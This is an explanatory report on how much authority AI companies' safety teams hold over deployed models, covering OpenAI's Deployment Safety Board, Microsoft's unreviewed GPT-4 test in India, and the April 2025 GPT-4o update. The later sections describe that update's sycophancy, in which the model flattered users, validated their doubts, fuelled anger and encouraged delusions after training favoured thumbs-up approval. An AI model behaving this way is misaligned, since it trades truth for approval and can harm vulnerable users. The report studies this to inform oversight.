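# How much authority AI companies' safety teams have over deployed products

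## What a safety team can control, and how to tell whether it does

Companies that offer AI models to the public also employ people to find and limit the harm those models may cause. Some test a model before launch, others monitor how people use it afterwards, and at some companies a board committee oversees the work. Together they make up the company's safety function. A separate product team launches, improves and grows the service that users see. Both work on the deployed model, which is a model that people outside the company can use, including its later updates.

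Authority over a deployed model is the power to stop its release, change how it behaves, withdraw it, or decide what the company publishes about its risks. Outsiders find this power hard to judge, because a company may have a large safety staff and run many tests yet leave every decision to someone else. The organisation chart helps little, partly because companies keep changing it. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was merging safety and research under a new vice-president in July 2026. A month later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, and said that its research leads for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to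 its head of safety. Neither account shows whether any of these people could have stopped a launch.

### From training to public use

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write replies. Companies frequently update the model, often without changing its name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company made five major updates to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, in about a year. It also describes how an update reaches the public.

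Training is the first stage. Engineers start by training a base model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to prompts, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Some signals reward correct answers, others helpful or safe ones, and others answers that users like.

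The relative weights of these signals affect how the model behaves. A simplified example with invented numbers has only two signals, safety with a weight of 0.3 and popularity with a weight of 0.1. A reply that gently contradicts the user scores 1 for safety and 0.2 for popularity, for a total of 0.32. A flattering reply scores 0.5 and 1, for a total of 0.25, so training favours the honest reply. If an engineer raises the weight of popularity to 0.3, the totals become 0.36 and 0.45, and training favours flattery even though the safety signal hasn't changed. Anyone who sets the weights is therefore making safety decisions, even if they are not on the safety team.

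Companies also write rules for how the model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. These rules take effect only when staff build them into the training, the tests or the system prompt, the standing instructions that the company gives the model before each conversation. Filters are software, separate from the model, that checks what a user asks or what the model answers and blocks the text or passes it to a human reviewer.

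Before release, staff run the candidate model on fixed sets of questions, and experienced colleagues talk to it at length to assess its behaviour. Safety tests follow, some of which can block the launch. Finally, the company runs an A/B test, in which it gives a small number of users the new version while the rest keep the old one, and compares the two groups on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and frequency of use. An A/B test already exposes members of the public to the model, so a safety check has to come before it.

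A release gate is a review that a model or update must pass before it reaches users. What the gate covers matters as much as whether it exists. OpenAI says that in early 2025 the tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, while its tests for deception and invented facts mainly tracked progress. In May 2025 the company promised to treat such behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch. A company may also place a gate before its own employees start using a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal use and external release as separate stages with protections for each.

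A company can limit a release by admitting a small or vetted group first, checking identities, or capping how much each customer may use. After release, it relies on monitoring. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, describes monitoring that combines automated detection with human review and investigations. Warnings may also come from employees, users or the press. OpenAI (2025) made its platform safety teams responsible for monitoring models in use and enforcing its usage policies.

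If monitoring turns up a serious fault, the company can roll back the release, replacing it with an earlier version. Changing the system prompt is often quicker, but cruder. When OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025, staff changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce the damage, then began a full rollback on Monday that took around 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* then announced changes to training as well, since a prompt steers a model without removing its learned tendencies.

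The last point of control is information about a model's safety. A system card, which some companies call a model card, is a published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI published system cards describing its safety testing for "big new launches", but not for smaller updates.

Companies divide this work differently, so the table lists typical owners. The times are rough orders of magnitude, except for the rollback time.

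| Point of control | Usual owner | How fast a change takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and reward | Research staff | Weeks or more, because the model needs new training and new tests |
| Written behaviour rules | Policy and model-behaviour staff | Weeks through training; hours through the system prompt |
| System prompt | Product or model-behaviour staff | Minutes to hours |
| Filters on input and output | Safety engineers | Hours for a new setting; weeks for a new filter |
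| Release gate | Safety staff run the tests; an executive often decides | At once, since users keep the old version |
| Limited access | Product and safety staff together | Hours |
| Monitoring | Platform safety staff | Hours to weeks to detect a fault; another control has to fix it |
| Rollback | Engineers, on the order of an executive or product lead | About a day in OpenAI's 2025 case |
| System card | Safety, legal and communications staff | On publication; the model itself stays the same |

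Under this division of labour, safety staff are best placed to find a problem but often have to ask a colleague elsewhere in the company to fix it. The outcome of that request depends on the safety staff's level of authority.

### Five grades of authority

Job descriptions tend to blur the matter. When OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the work "feeds directly into decisions" about releasing new models. Work can feed into a decision with or without any power to change it. It helps to distinguish five grades:

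1. Being informed. The safety team learns of a release and has no formal means of delaying it.
2. Being consulted. The person who decides must hear the team's view first and may set it aside.
3. Having to sign off. The launch needs the team's confirmation that the model meets a fixed list of requirements.
4. Holding a veto that someone can override. The team can stop the launch for any safety reason, including one that nobody foresaw, unless a more senior person decides to proceed. That decision is an override.
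5. Having the final decision. Nobody else in the company can reverse the team's answer on that launch.

Suppose a company plans to release a chatbot update on Tuesday. The model has passed every planned safety test, and users in the A/B test prefer it. On Monday, a tester reports on 200 long conversations in which a person talks about stopping a prescribed medicine. The new version encouraged the person to stop in 12 of them, and the old version did so in 1. The head of safety wants two weeks to retrain the model.

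If she has only the right to be informed, her email on Monday evening changes nothing and the update goes out on Tuesday. If she has the right to be consulted, she gets a meeting. The product lead listens, replies that 200 staged conversations prove little, and still launches on Tuesday, perhaps with an extra line in the system prompt.

Sign-off depends on the list of tests, and none of them covers medicines, so she has no grounds to withhold her signature. If the company had added a test for medicines a year earlier, the same 12 conversations could have stopped the launch.

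With a veto, she can stop it anyway. The product lead then takes the dispute to the chief executive, who on Thursday either supports her or overrides her and takes responsibility for the result. If she has the final decision instead, the retraining starts, and the chief executive can get a different decision only by changing her job or replacing her.

That possibility weakens even the highest grade. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) proposed that for models used inside a company, one team should run the tests and a separate, independent board should make the final decision. They conceded in a note that an outside board is not an infallible solution, because much depends on who can disband or overrule it.

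A single policy can also give a safety team different grades of authority over different decisions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its 2025 version, sets up a Safety Advisory Group (SAG) that reviews test results and safeguards for the most dangerous capabilities. The SAG has the final say on whether the framework covers a doubtful case, but it only makes recommendations about releases. The chief executive or a designee makes the release decision and may do so without the SAG's participation; in OpenAI's wording, the group cannot "filibuster". The company's leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The board may reverse the leadership's decisions. The SAG therefore has only a weak right to be consulted on releases, since the leadership can skip the consultation. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) judge the framework more harshly in the title of their paper,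 *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. The framework may soon change, since OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

The 2025 framework's scope limits this authority further. The framework tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and it covers an incremental update only if the model's capabilities have grown unexpectedly. The hypothetical update above would probably never reach the SAG, because a model needs no new capability in these areas to encourage a patient to stop taking a medicine.

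The wording of a rule can make authority look stronger than it is. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. This resembles a veto, but someone has to judge which level is acceptable. OpenAI refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for details of deployment governance, and under that framework the chief executive accepts the remaining risk.

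### Why the two sides pull apart

Even well-meaning people would quarrel over releases, because their employers measure them on different things. Some who took part in these disputes have described them as something like a contest between conscience and greed. Fortune (2024) reported that Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher who left OpenAI that year, accused the company of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products". He may have been right about OpenAI.

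A product team has a launch date and a user count, and an A/B test gives it plenty of data within days. The safety team looks for harms that may be rare, take months to appear, or never show up in the company's data. Suppose an update seriously harms one user in a million each week, and 100,000 people try it in a week-long A/B test. The test has about a 10% chance of including even one case. OpenAI put ChatGPT's 2025 audience at 500 million people a week, and at that scale the same rate would mean 500 cases a week.

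A test can find no cases of a problem even when many users are affected. If a test of *n* people finds none, the usual statistical rule excludes, with 95% confidence, only rates above roughly 3/*n*. With 100,000 people tested, that limit is 3 in 100,000, which would still allow 15,000 cases a week among 500 million users. The calculation also assumes that staff would recognise a case when they saw one, but a user whom the chatbot has encouraged to stop taking a medicine may well press the thumbs-up button.

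A company also sees right away when a safety measure delays someone's targets or uses more computing, but the harm that the measure prevents isn't recorded. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring OpenAI described in August 2026 adds about 20% in computing overhead. A safety team can be too cautious, though, if its managers blame it for every accident and never for a late launch. It then has reason to keep asking for more tests, while users go without an improvement that might have helped them. OpenAI guards against this by asking the SAG to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

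The outcome of such disputes depends on who has which powers, not on good intentions. The answers to five questions show who has them in each case that follows.

1. Who could stop the release? The answer should name a person or body and the grade of authority it held. A refusal that actually held up a launch is better evidence than a clause in a policy.

2. What evidence counted? In the invented launch, the tester's 12 conversations carried no weight under sign-off and were enough under a veto. Some companies accept only scores from tests they chose in advance, which leaves an unexpected fault with no route into the decision.

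3. Who could override the objection, and did anyone record it? An override with a name and reasons attached allows a board or a court to examine it later. Under the 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI documents the SAG's decision and reasoning. The passages on internal governance contain no separate duty to record why the leadership departed from the group's advice.

4. Who could act after release, and how fast? A team with access to the system prompt can respond the same night. One that must first persuade an executive to order a rollback may lose days, during which people go on using the model.

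5. What did the public learn? A company may publish its test results, its reasons for releasing the model, both or neither, and it may do so before launch or long afterwards. For major deployments OpenAI undertook in 2025 to publish its reasoning as well as its results, while reserving the right to redact or summarise them to protect safety or intellectual property.

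## OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board and the releases that went round it

For several years, OpenAI's main check on new models before public release was the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which it ran jointly with Microsoft, a major investor. Former OpenAI employees and directors have since described a Microsoft test that skipped the board's review, and a dispute over whether another model needed it. Some of them gave their accounts under oath in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, brought against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026.

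### How the DSB worked

OpenAI develops its models on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft builds those models into its own products, such as the search engine Bing, so either company can release the same model to the public. Microsoft (2023) explained in a paper for that year's AI Safety Summit in Britain that the companies had set up the processes of the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds. A model that crossed a threshold had to go through the DSB before its first release, or before either company built it into a product.

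For each review, staff from both companies documented how they had identified, measured and managed the model's risks. Where appropriate, they included results from adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, and from evaluations by outsiders. Microsoft then did its own review of the finished product rather than the model alone, because filters and other limits in the product can reduce a risk. Microsoft reported that several models had gone through the DSB, including GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's most capable model.

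In this account, Microsoft did not name the DSB's members or explain how they reached a decision, what happened if the two companies disagreed, or who judged whether a model had crossed a threshold. The last omission mattered because later disputes were mostly about whether a model had to go to the DSB at all.

### The Bing test in India

Microsoft launched a chatbot in Bing in February 2023. Within days, New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published a conversation in which it called itself Sydney and said it loved him. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India seemed to have used the same chatbot months earlier. Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature there since late 2020, using "earlier models".

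In June 2024, The New York Times published an article about OpenAI employees who thought the company was reckless. One of them was Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024. He said that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He had heard that Microsoft didn't have the approval of the Deployment Safety Board (DSB). By his account, the DSB learned of the test only through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch.

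Much of this was second-hand, and Microsoft denied it. Its spokesman, Frank Shaw, said that the Indian tests did not use GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that Microsoft first released GPT-4 technology in early 2023, after a "predecessor" of the DSB had approved it. The complaint looked weak at the time, and Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that it was Kokotajlo's only specific allegation in the article.

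After the denial, Microsoft confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), an Indian outlet's summary of an investigation by The New Yorker. Shaw's remark about a predecessor is also hard to reconcile with Microsoft's paper, which dates the DSB's processes to 2021, before the test.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified in May 2026 that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board evaluated it. She said the model didn't pose a huge risk, but she was concerned about the need "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

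Her point holds even if nobody came to harm. Someone who skips a review because they think the model is harmless has already made the judgement that the review was supposed to check, and they may be just as confident about a more dangerous model. But a company that sends every small trial to a committee will delay a lot of harmless work. A written exemption for small trials would prevent that delay, as long as the reviewers write it rather than the people who want to launch.

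According to Madhyamam, The New Yorker reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway. If so, OpenAI had no effective way to hold its partner to the joint rules. A New Yorker passage that thezvi quoted in *OpenAI #16* describes an employee taking Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur and one of the nonprofit's directors, aside after a meeting to ask whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors, who had the power to dismiss him, for many hours without mentioning it. Madhyamam also says that OpenAI's leadership did not learn of the test at the time, so it is uncertain how much Altman knew when he gave those briefings.

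### Whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review

The second dispute arose inside OpenAI, over a later version of GPT-4. On 6 May 2026 jurors watched a recorded deposition by Mira Murati, the company's former chief technology officer. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department saw no need for the Deployment Safety Board to review a new model. Asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, as she understood it, Murati answered "No." *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, citing The New Yorker.

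Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, who headed the legal department, and testified that his account did not match Altman's. She called the difference a "misalignment". The mismatch alone could have come from a misunderstanding between the two men, but Murati's "No" goes further. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* that she also said Altman was "not always" candid with her by the autumn of 2023.

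Her quoted words describe what Altman told her and do not establish that GPT-4 Turbo reached users without a review. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, did make that claim, and he asked an expert witness, the former Columbia Law School dean David Schizer, to assume it was true. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site that covered the hearing, reported that Schizer estimated his fees from Musk's side at $300,000 to $375,000. His principle is much the same as Campbell's, but his answer is not evidence of what happened.

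On the stand, Altman defended his honesty in general terms, saying "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that OpenAI's lawyers argued Musk had sued to damage a competitor of his own AI company, xAI. Neither reply explains why Altman's version differed from Kwon's.

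Murati's account calls for some caution because she now runs a rival company, but she was hardly a partisan of Musk's. She recalled him "creating chaos" among OpenAI's executives, and in 2023 she supported Altman's return after the directors dismissed him because she feared the company would fall apart, according to Particle's *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. Her account of the conversation with Kwon deserves more weight than a general complaint about Altman's character because it is specific and she gave it under oath.

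She was also senior enough to ask the head of the legal department herself. A tester several levels below her would probably have had to accept the chief executive's word that the lawyers had settled the matter. The model could then have been released without anyone formally rejecting a safety objection, because nobody would have known there was a decision to object to.

### What OpenAI's directors heard

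Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 until late 2023, made another allegation about the DSB. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

This dispute differs from the other two in the models involved, the dates and the people Altman is said to have misinformed. The three are easy to confuse, especially since McCauley, Toner and Murati all complained about his candour.

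| Dispute | When | What happened to the review | What witnesses or reports allege about Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing in India | 2022 | Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4 without the DSB's approval | He did not tell the directors |
| Enhancements to GPT-4 | Winter 2022 | The DSB approved one of three | He told the directors that it had approved all three |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2023 | Altman and Kwon gave different accounts of whether the model needed one | He told Murati that the lawyers saw no need for it |

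McCauley's evidence about India therefore doesn't corroborate Murati's evidence about GPT-4 Turbo, but it does support a wider complaint about oversight. In her own video deposition, McCauley said that the nonprofit's structure depended on the leadership keeping the directors informed, and that the directors had come to doubt "what the CEO was telling us". Toner had made a similar charge two years earlier, in an interview described in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024). She accused Altman of withholding information for years and said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

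The directors had more formal power than anyone else in these disputes. They could dismiss the chief executive, and did so in November 2023, though he returned within days. But they could not ask anyone to stop a test unless they knew it had begun. DSB approval was supposed to reassure them about the models, but according to Toner, they received a false report of what the DSB had approved.

### Nine days to test GPT-4o

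OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, about a year before it had to withdraw an update to the same model. Safety staff did get to test GPT-4o before the launch, but in October 2024 Fortune (2024), citing people familiar with the matter, reported that employees had been given just nine days for safety testing.

The number of days means little unless we know what the tests involved. Staff can reuse tests from an earlier model, and a large team can run many at once, but some steps have to happen in sequence. Suppose a full round of testing takes six days and correcting a serious fault takes five. If the team finds a fault at the end of the first round, the corrected model is ready on day eleven and the second round ends on day seventeen. With nine days, the team can find the fault but can't confirm that the correction worked. The company must then delay the model or release it with the fault,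 and unless the team holds a veto, someone else makes that choice.

A short schedule also makes a clean result less informative. If testers can read 300 conversations a day, they can read 2,700 in nine days. By the 3/*n* rule from the previous section, finding no case of a problem would exclude only rates above about 1 in 900. In thirty days they could read 9,000 conversations and exclude rates above about 1 in 3,000. These numbers are invented, but the same limit applies to any test that depends on human readers.

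That August, after a number of safety researchers had left, an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that the company took pride in its record on both capability and safety. The statement did not address GPT-4o's schedule. Since the nine-day figure comes from unnamed sources, it is reasonable evidence that the staff felt rushed but weak evidence that they missed anything dangerous.

### Who decides what goes through the gate

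A release gate protects users only if someone other than the people launching a model decides which models must pass through it. However strict the DSB's standards were, they would have made no difference to a model it never received.

In India, Microsoft put the model into Bing without waiting for the review. With GPT-4 Turbo, according to Murati, the chief executive relied on a legal opinion that the head of the legal department did not confirm. He reportedly asked the lawyers whether the company *had* to hold a review. Lawyers can answer that by reading the agreement with Microsoft, without learning how the model behaves. A safety reviewer would more likely ask what had changed since the last version and whether the earlier tests still applied.

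A safety team may have the right to test every model but not to move the launch date. The people who set that date then decide how thorough the testing can be.

A company could reverse the default by requiring a review of every model and public trial unless the reviewers granted a written exemption. Engineers could build the same rule into the software that connects users to models, so that a model without a recorded approval wouldn't run. But reviewers who set the scope of their own work have little reason to keep it small, and a product team could wait weeks for permission to make a trivial change. A time limit on exemption requests would reduce that problem, and the chief executive could overrule a refusal in writing. Under such a rule, Altman could still have launched GPT-4 Turbo without a review, but he would have had to sign a written decision to do so.

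OpenAI has since moved some way in this direction. The Safety Advisory Group now has the final say on whether the 2025 *Preparedness Framework* covers a doubtful case, which is the kind of decision that was at issue with GPT-4 Turbo.

### What the trial was about

The jury in *Musk v. Altman* heard a good deal about safety reviews, but its job was to consider Musk's claim that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had abandoned the charity's mission in order to enrich insiders. Musk sought tens of billions of dollars in damages, the reversal of OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, and the removal of both men from their posts. Fortune (2026) reported that he wanted the damages to go to OpenAI's charitable arm.

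Testimony about the DSB was only indirectly relevant to this claim, as evidence of whether Altman was trustworthy and whether the company still took its mission seriously. OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. That may have hurt Musk's standing with the jury, but it has no bearing on whether Microsoft skipped a review in 2022. Closing arguments were due on 14 May 2026. Nobody had asked the jury to decide whether the DSB's reviews were adequate, so a verdict for either side would leave that question open.

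### The five questions

1. Who could stop the release? Both Kokotajlo and Microsoft's spokesman described a process in which a model needed approval, so the DSB or its predecessor had at least the power to sign off. The best sign that it used this power is Toner's account, in which it had approved only one of three changes to GPT-4. It did not stop the Indian test. For GPT-4o, the reporting on the nine days does not identify anyone on the safety side who could have postponed the launch.

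2. What evidence counted? A formal review drew on test results and written risk assessments. In the argument over GPT-4 Turbo, the disputed evidence was a legal opinion. Reports of Bing's strange behaviour in India did reach the DSB, Kokotajlo said, but didn't lead it to act.

3. Who could override the objection, and did anyone record it? None of the witnesses described a formal override. Microsoft reportedly went ahead in India against OpenAI's advice, which was simpler than asking the DSB and having to overrule a refusal. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told The New Yorker that the breach was "just kind of completely ignored".

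4. Who could act after release, and how fast? Microsoft operated Bing, so it held the practical controls. Its 2023 paper lists several that it used on the chatbot, including content filters, a system prompt and a cap on the length of each conversation. The DSB had no comparable controls in Microsoft's description, which covers only reviews before release.

5. What did the public learn? People in India used GPT-4 without knowing it. The first public allegation came about two years later from a former employee, and Microsoft denied it before confirming that the test had taken place. The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo reached a jury only because Musk had sued over something else, and the nine-day schedule became public through unnamed sources.

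## A ChatGPT update released over testers' doubts

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. The update had gone through OpenAI's usual checks, unlike the version of GPT-4 that Microsoft tried out in India. It did well on the formal tests, and users in the A/B test liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. On 28 April the company began to withdraw the update because it flattered users and agreed with them far too readily.

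Researchers call this fault sycophancy, which means seeking the user's approval at the expense of the truth or the user's own interests. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says sycophantic models tailor their answers to look better to the person judging them without being better. OpenAI acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the April version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user jokingly proposed opening a café selling soggy cereal, the model answered that the idea had potential. That did no harm, but the same habit is dangerous when a user thinks the neighbours are spying on him.

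### How approval got into the training

The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The same shift in weights occurs in the invented example in the first section, where the flattering reply won once popularity counted for more.

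A thumbs-down usually marks a real fault, but a thumbs-up is harder to interpret because people also give one when an answer agrees with them. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, as saying that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. People who use ChatGPT's buttons are always judging answers to their own prompts.

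Testing the changes one at a time could easily have missed the problem. Suppose a model endorses a user's mistake in 20% of test questions, and each of three changes adds 3 percentage points. With 300 questions per version, a 3-point difference would be hard to distinguish from chance. The combined 9-point increase would probably be noticeable, but only if someone tested the finished model for sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process included no such test.

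### What the testers noticed

The fullest outside account is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had built many candidate versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. One that staff came to call HH did best in the A/B test. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

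Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH by hand. One member told the reporters that the team found it too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

In OpenAI's own account, the warning was vaguer. The company said that testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, that some were more concerned about tone and style, and that others had said the model "felt" slightly off. Both accounts could be true if staff discussed sycophancy among themselves but left it out of their formal feedback. The difference matters because a decision-maker can set aside a vague unease more easily than a named fault. The Times relied on unnamed employees and OpenAI was explaining its own mistake, so neither account is conclusive.

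OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. They were also researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not yet made that work part of the release process. OpenAI's rival Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

It is still unclear who decided to launch the update. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing it, but the reporters do not say that he made the final decision. They write that "performance metrics won out over vibes". In its explanation, OpenAI says only that "we decided to launch the model" because of positive signals from users.

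The Model Behavior team had, in effect, only a right to be consulted. It was also an unusual source for a safety warning, since it had spent years making the chatbot warmer. The formal safety tests could block a launch, but they detected no problem because they dealt mostly with malicious users.

### Usage figures against expert judgement

OpenAI's choice was less foolish than it looks in hindsight. Lambert estimates that a company checks perhaps hundreds of signals before a release, and almost all of them were favourable for this update. Researchers are trained to trust what they can measure. New models often seem odd, and testers can find it hard to tell whether this matters, so a company that cancelled every update that bothered a tester would release very few.

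Suppose, as an invented example, that one update in ten has a serious fault, and that testers express unease about 90% of the faulty updates and a third of the sound ones. Out of 100 updates, they would flag 9 faulty ones and 30 sound ones. A flagged update would then have about a 23% chance of being seriously faulty, compared with 10% for updates overall. That would justify taking a few days to find out what is bothering the testers, but not cancelling the update.

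OpenAI could not have answered that question with the A/B test, even with more users, because the test measured whether people liked the new version and came back to it, and flattery tends to improve both figures. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the rate at which users returned each day or week had become an important measure for the product team by April 2025.

Some people in the AI field suspected that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose. Lambert rejects this and blames an error in training and testing. He spoke with people who train model behaviour at several companies and concluded that retaining users "isn't remotely on their radar". He may well be right about them, but a company can end up favouring flattery without anyone intending it if a product team picks the version people return to most often.

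### Why an A/B test misses rare harm

Popularity figures are a poor way to detect common faults and almost useless for detecting rare ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the new version handles 20,000 conversations in an A/B test, and staff read them all and find no case of severe harm. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no case in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For small rates, this falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the basis of the 3/*n* rule from the first section, which here puts the upper limit on the true rate at about 3 in 20,000.

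If 500 million weekly users have one conversation each, that rate would mean at most 75,000 severe cases a week, and the true number could be zero. To lower that upper limit to 500 cases a week, the company would need 3 million conversations without a severe case.

Real A/B tests are weaker than this, because staff look at totals and don't read every conversation. Suppose each of the 20,000 conversations involved a different user, and three users had a mental health crisis. If all three stopped using ChatGPT, the share of users who returned would fall by 0.015 percentage points, which nobody would notice. If they became dependent on it and came back every day, the share would rise. A short test would also miss delusions that take weeks to develop.

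Safety staff can get around this, without waiting for a user to be harmed, by measuring the common behavior that leads to the rare harm. They could write 200 messages in which a user proposes something plainly unwise, send them to the old and new versions of the model, and count how often each approves. An increase from 20% to 40% would be far too large to attribute to chance. An experienced tester does something similar informally, and may sense after a few dozen ordinary conversations that a model agrees with everything.

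### The defence that OpenAI reversed it within days

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and watched early use over the weekend. On Sunday it changed the system prompt in response to what it saw, and on Monday it began the rollback described in the first section. Lambert estimates that the episode lasted about three and a half days and thinks OpenAI responded very well. On 2 May the company published an unusually detailed explanation, in which it called the launch "the wrong call".

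This is a reasonable defence of how OpenAI dealt with HH. No company can foresee every fault, and a quick rollback limits the damage from the ones it misses. But HH was easy to catch because its flattery was obvious in ordinary conversations, and users began complaining and posting examples straight away. A model that behaved badly with only a few people would not have caused the same outcry.

The defence is much weaker for GPT-4o as a whole. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which staff called GG and the company described as having "more balanced behavior". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was sycophantic too. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

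Signs of trouble had appeared in March, when Altman and other leaders received strange emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, the company's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child abuse material, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress, so OpenAI had no good way to tell how many such users there were.

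The safety researchers had already suggested that ChatGPT prompt people in very long sessions to take a break. With the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), they had followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. That doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused these outcomes, since lonely people may use it more. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers weren't sure how hard to press the product team. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. The proposal lapsed for months, until reports of serious harm revived it.

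### What OpenAI promised and what followed

In its explanation of 2 May, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch. Problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could now block a release, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. The company would also add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a version first. It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

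This was a large change on paper, since the objection to HH would have been enough to stop the launch if OpenAI had followed such a rule. But a promise to block launches on qualitative evidence gives testers a veto only if they decide when the evidence is strong enough. OpenAI did not say who could invoke the rule, or what would happen if the testers and the head of ChatGPT disagreed.

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional ideas. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. OpenAI also began searching for conversations about suicide and self-harm, and added reminders to take breaks.

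OpenAI also started counting the affected users. In a sample of conversations after GPT-5's release, the safety team found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. With 800 million people using ChatGPT each week, that would be 560,000 people. A further 0.15%, or about 1.2 million, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. Some users would be ill anyway, so these figures do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's condition. But a test with a few thousand users could easily miss problems this rare.

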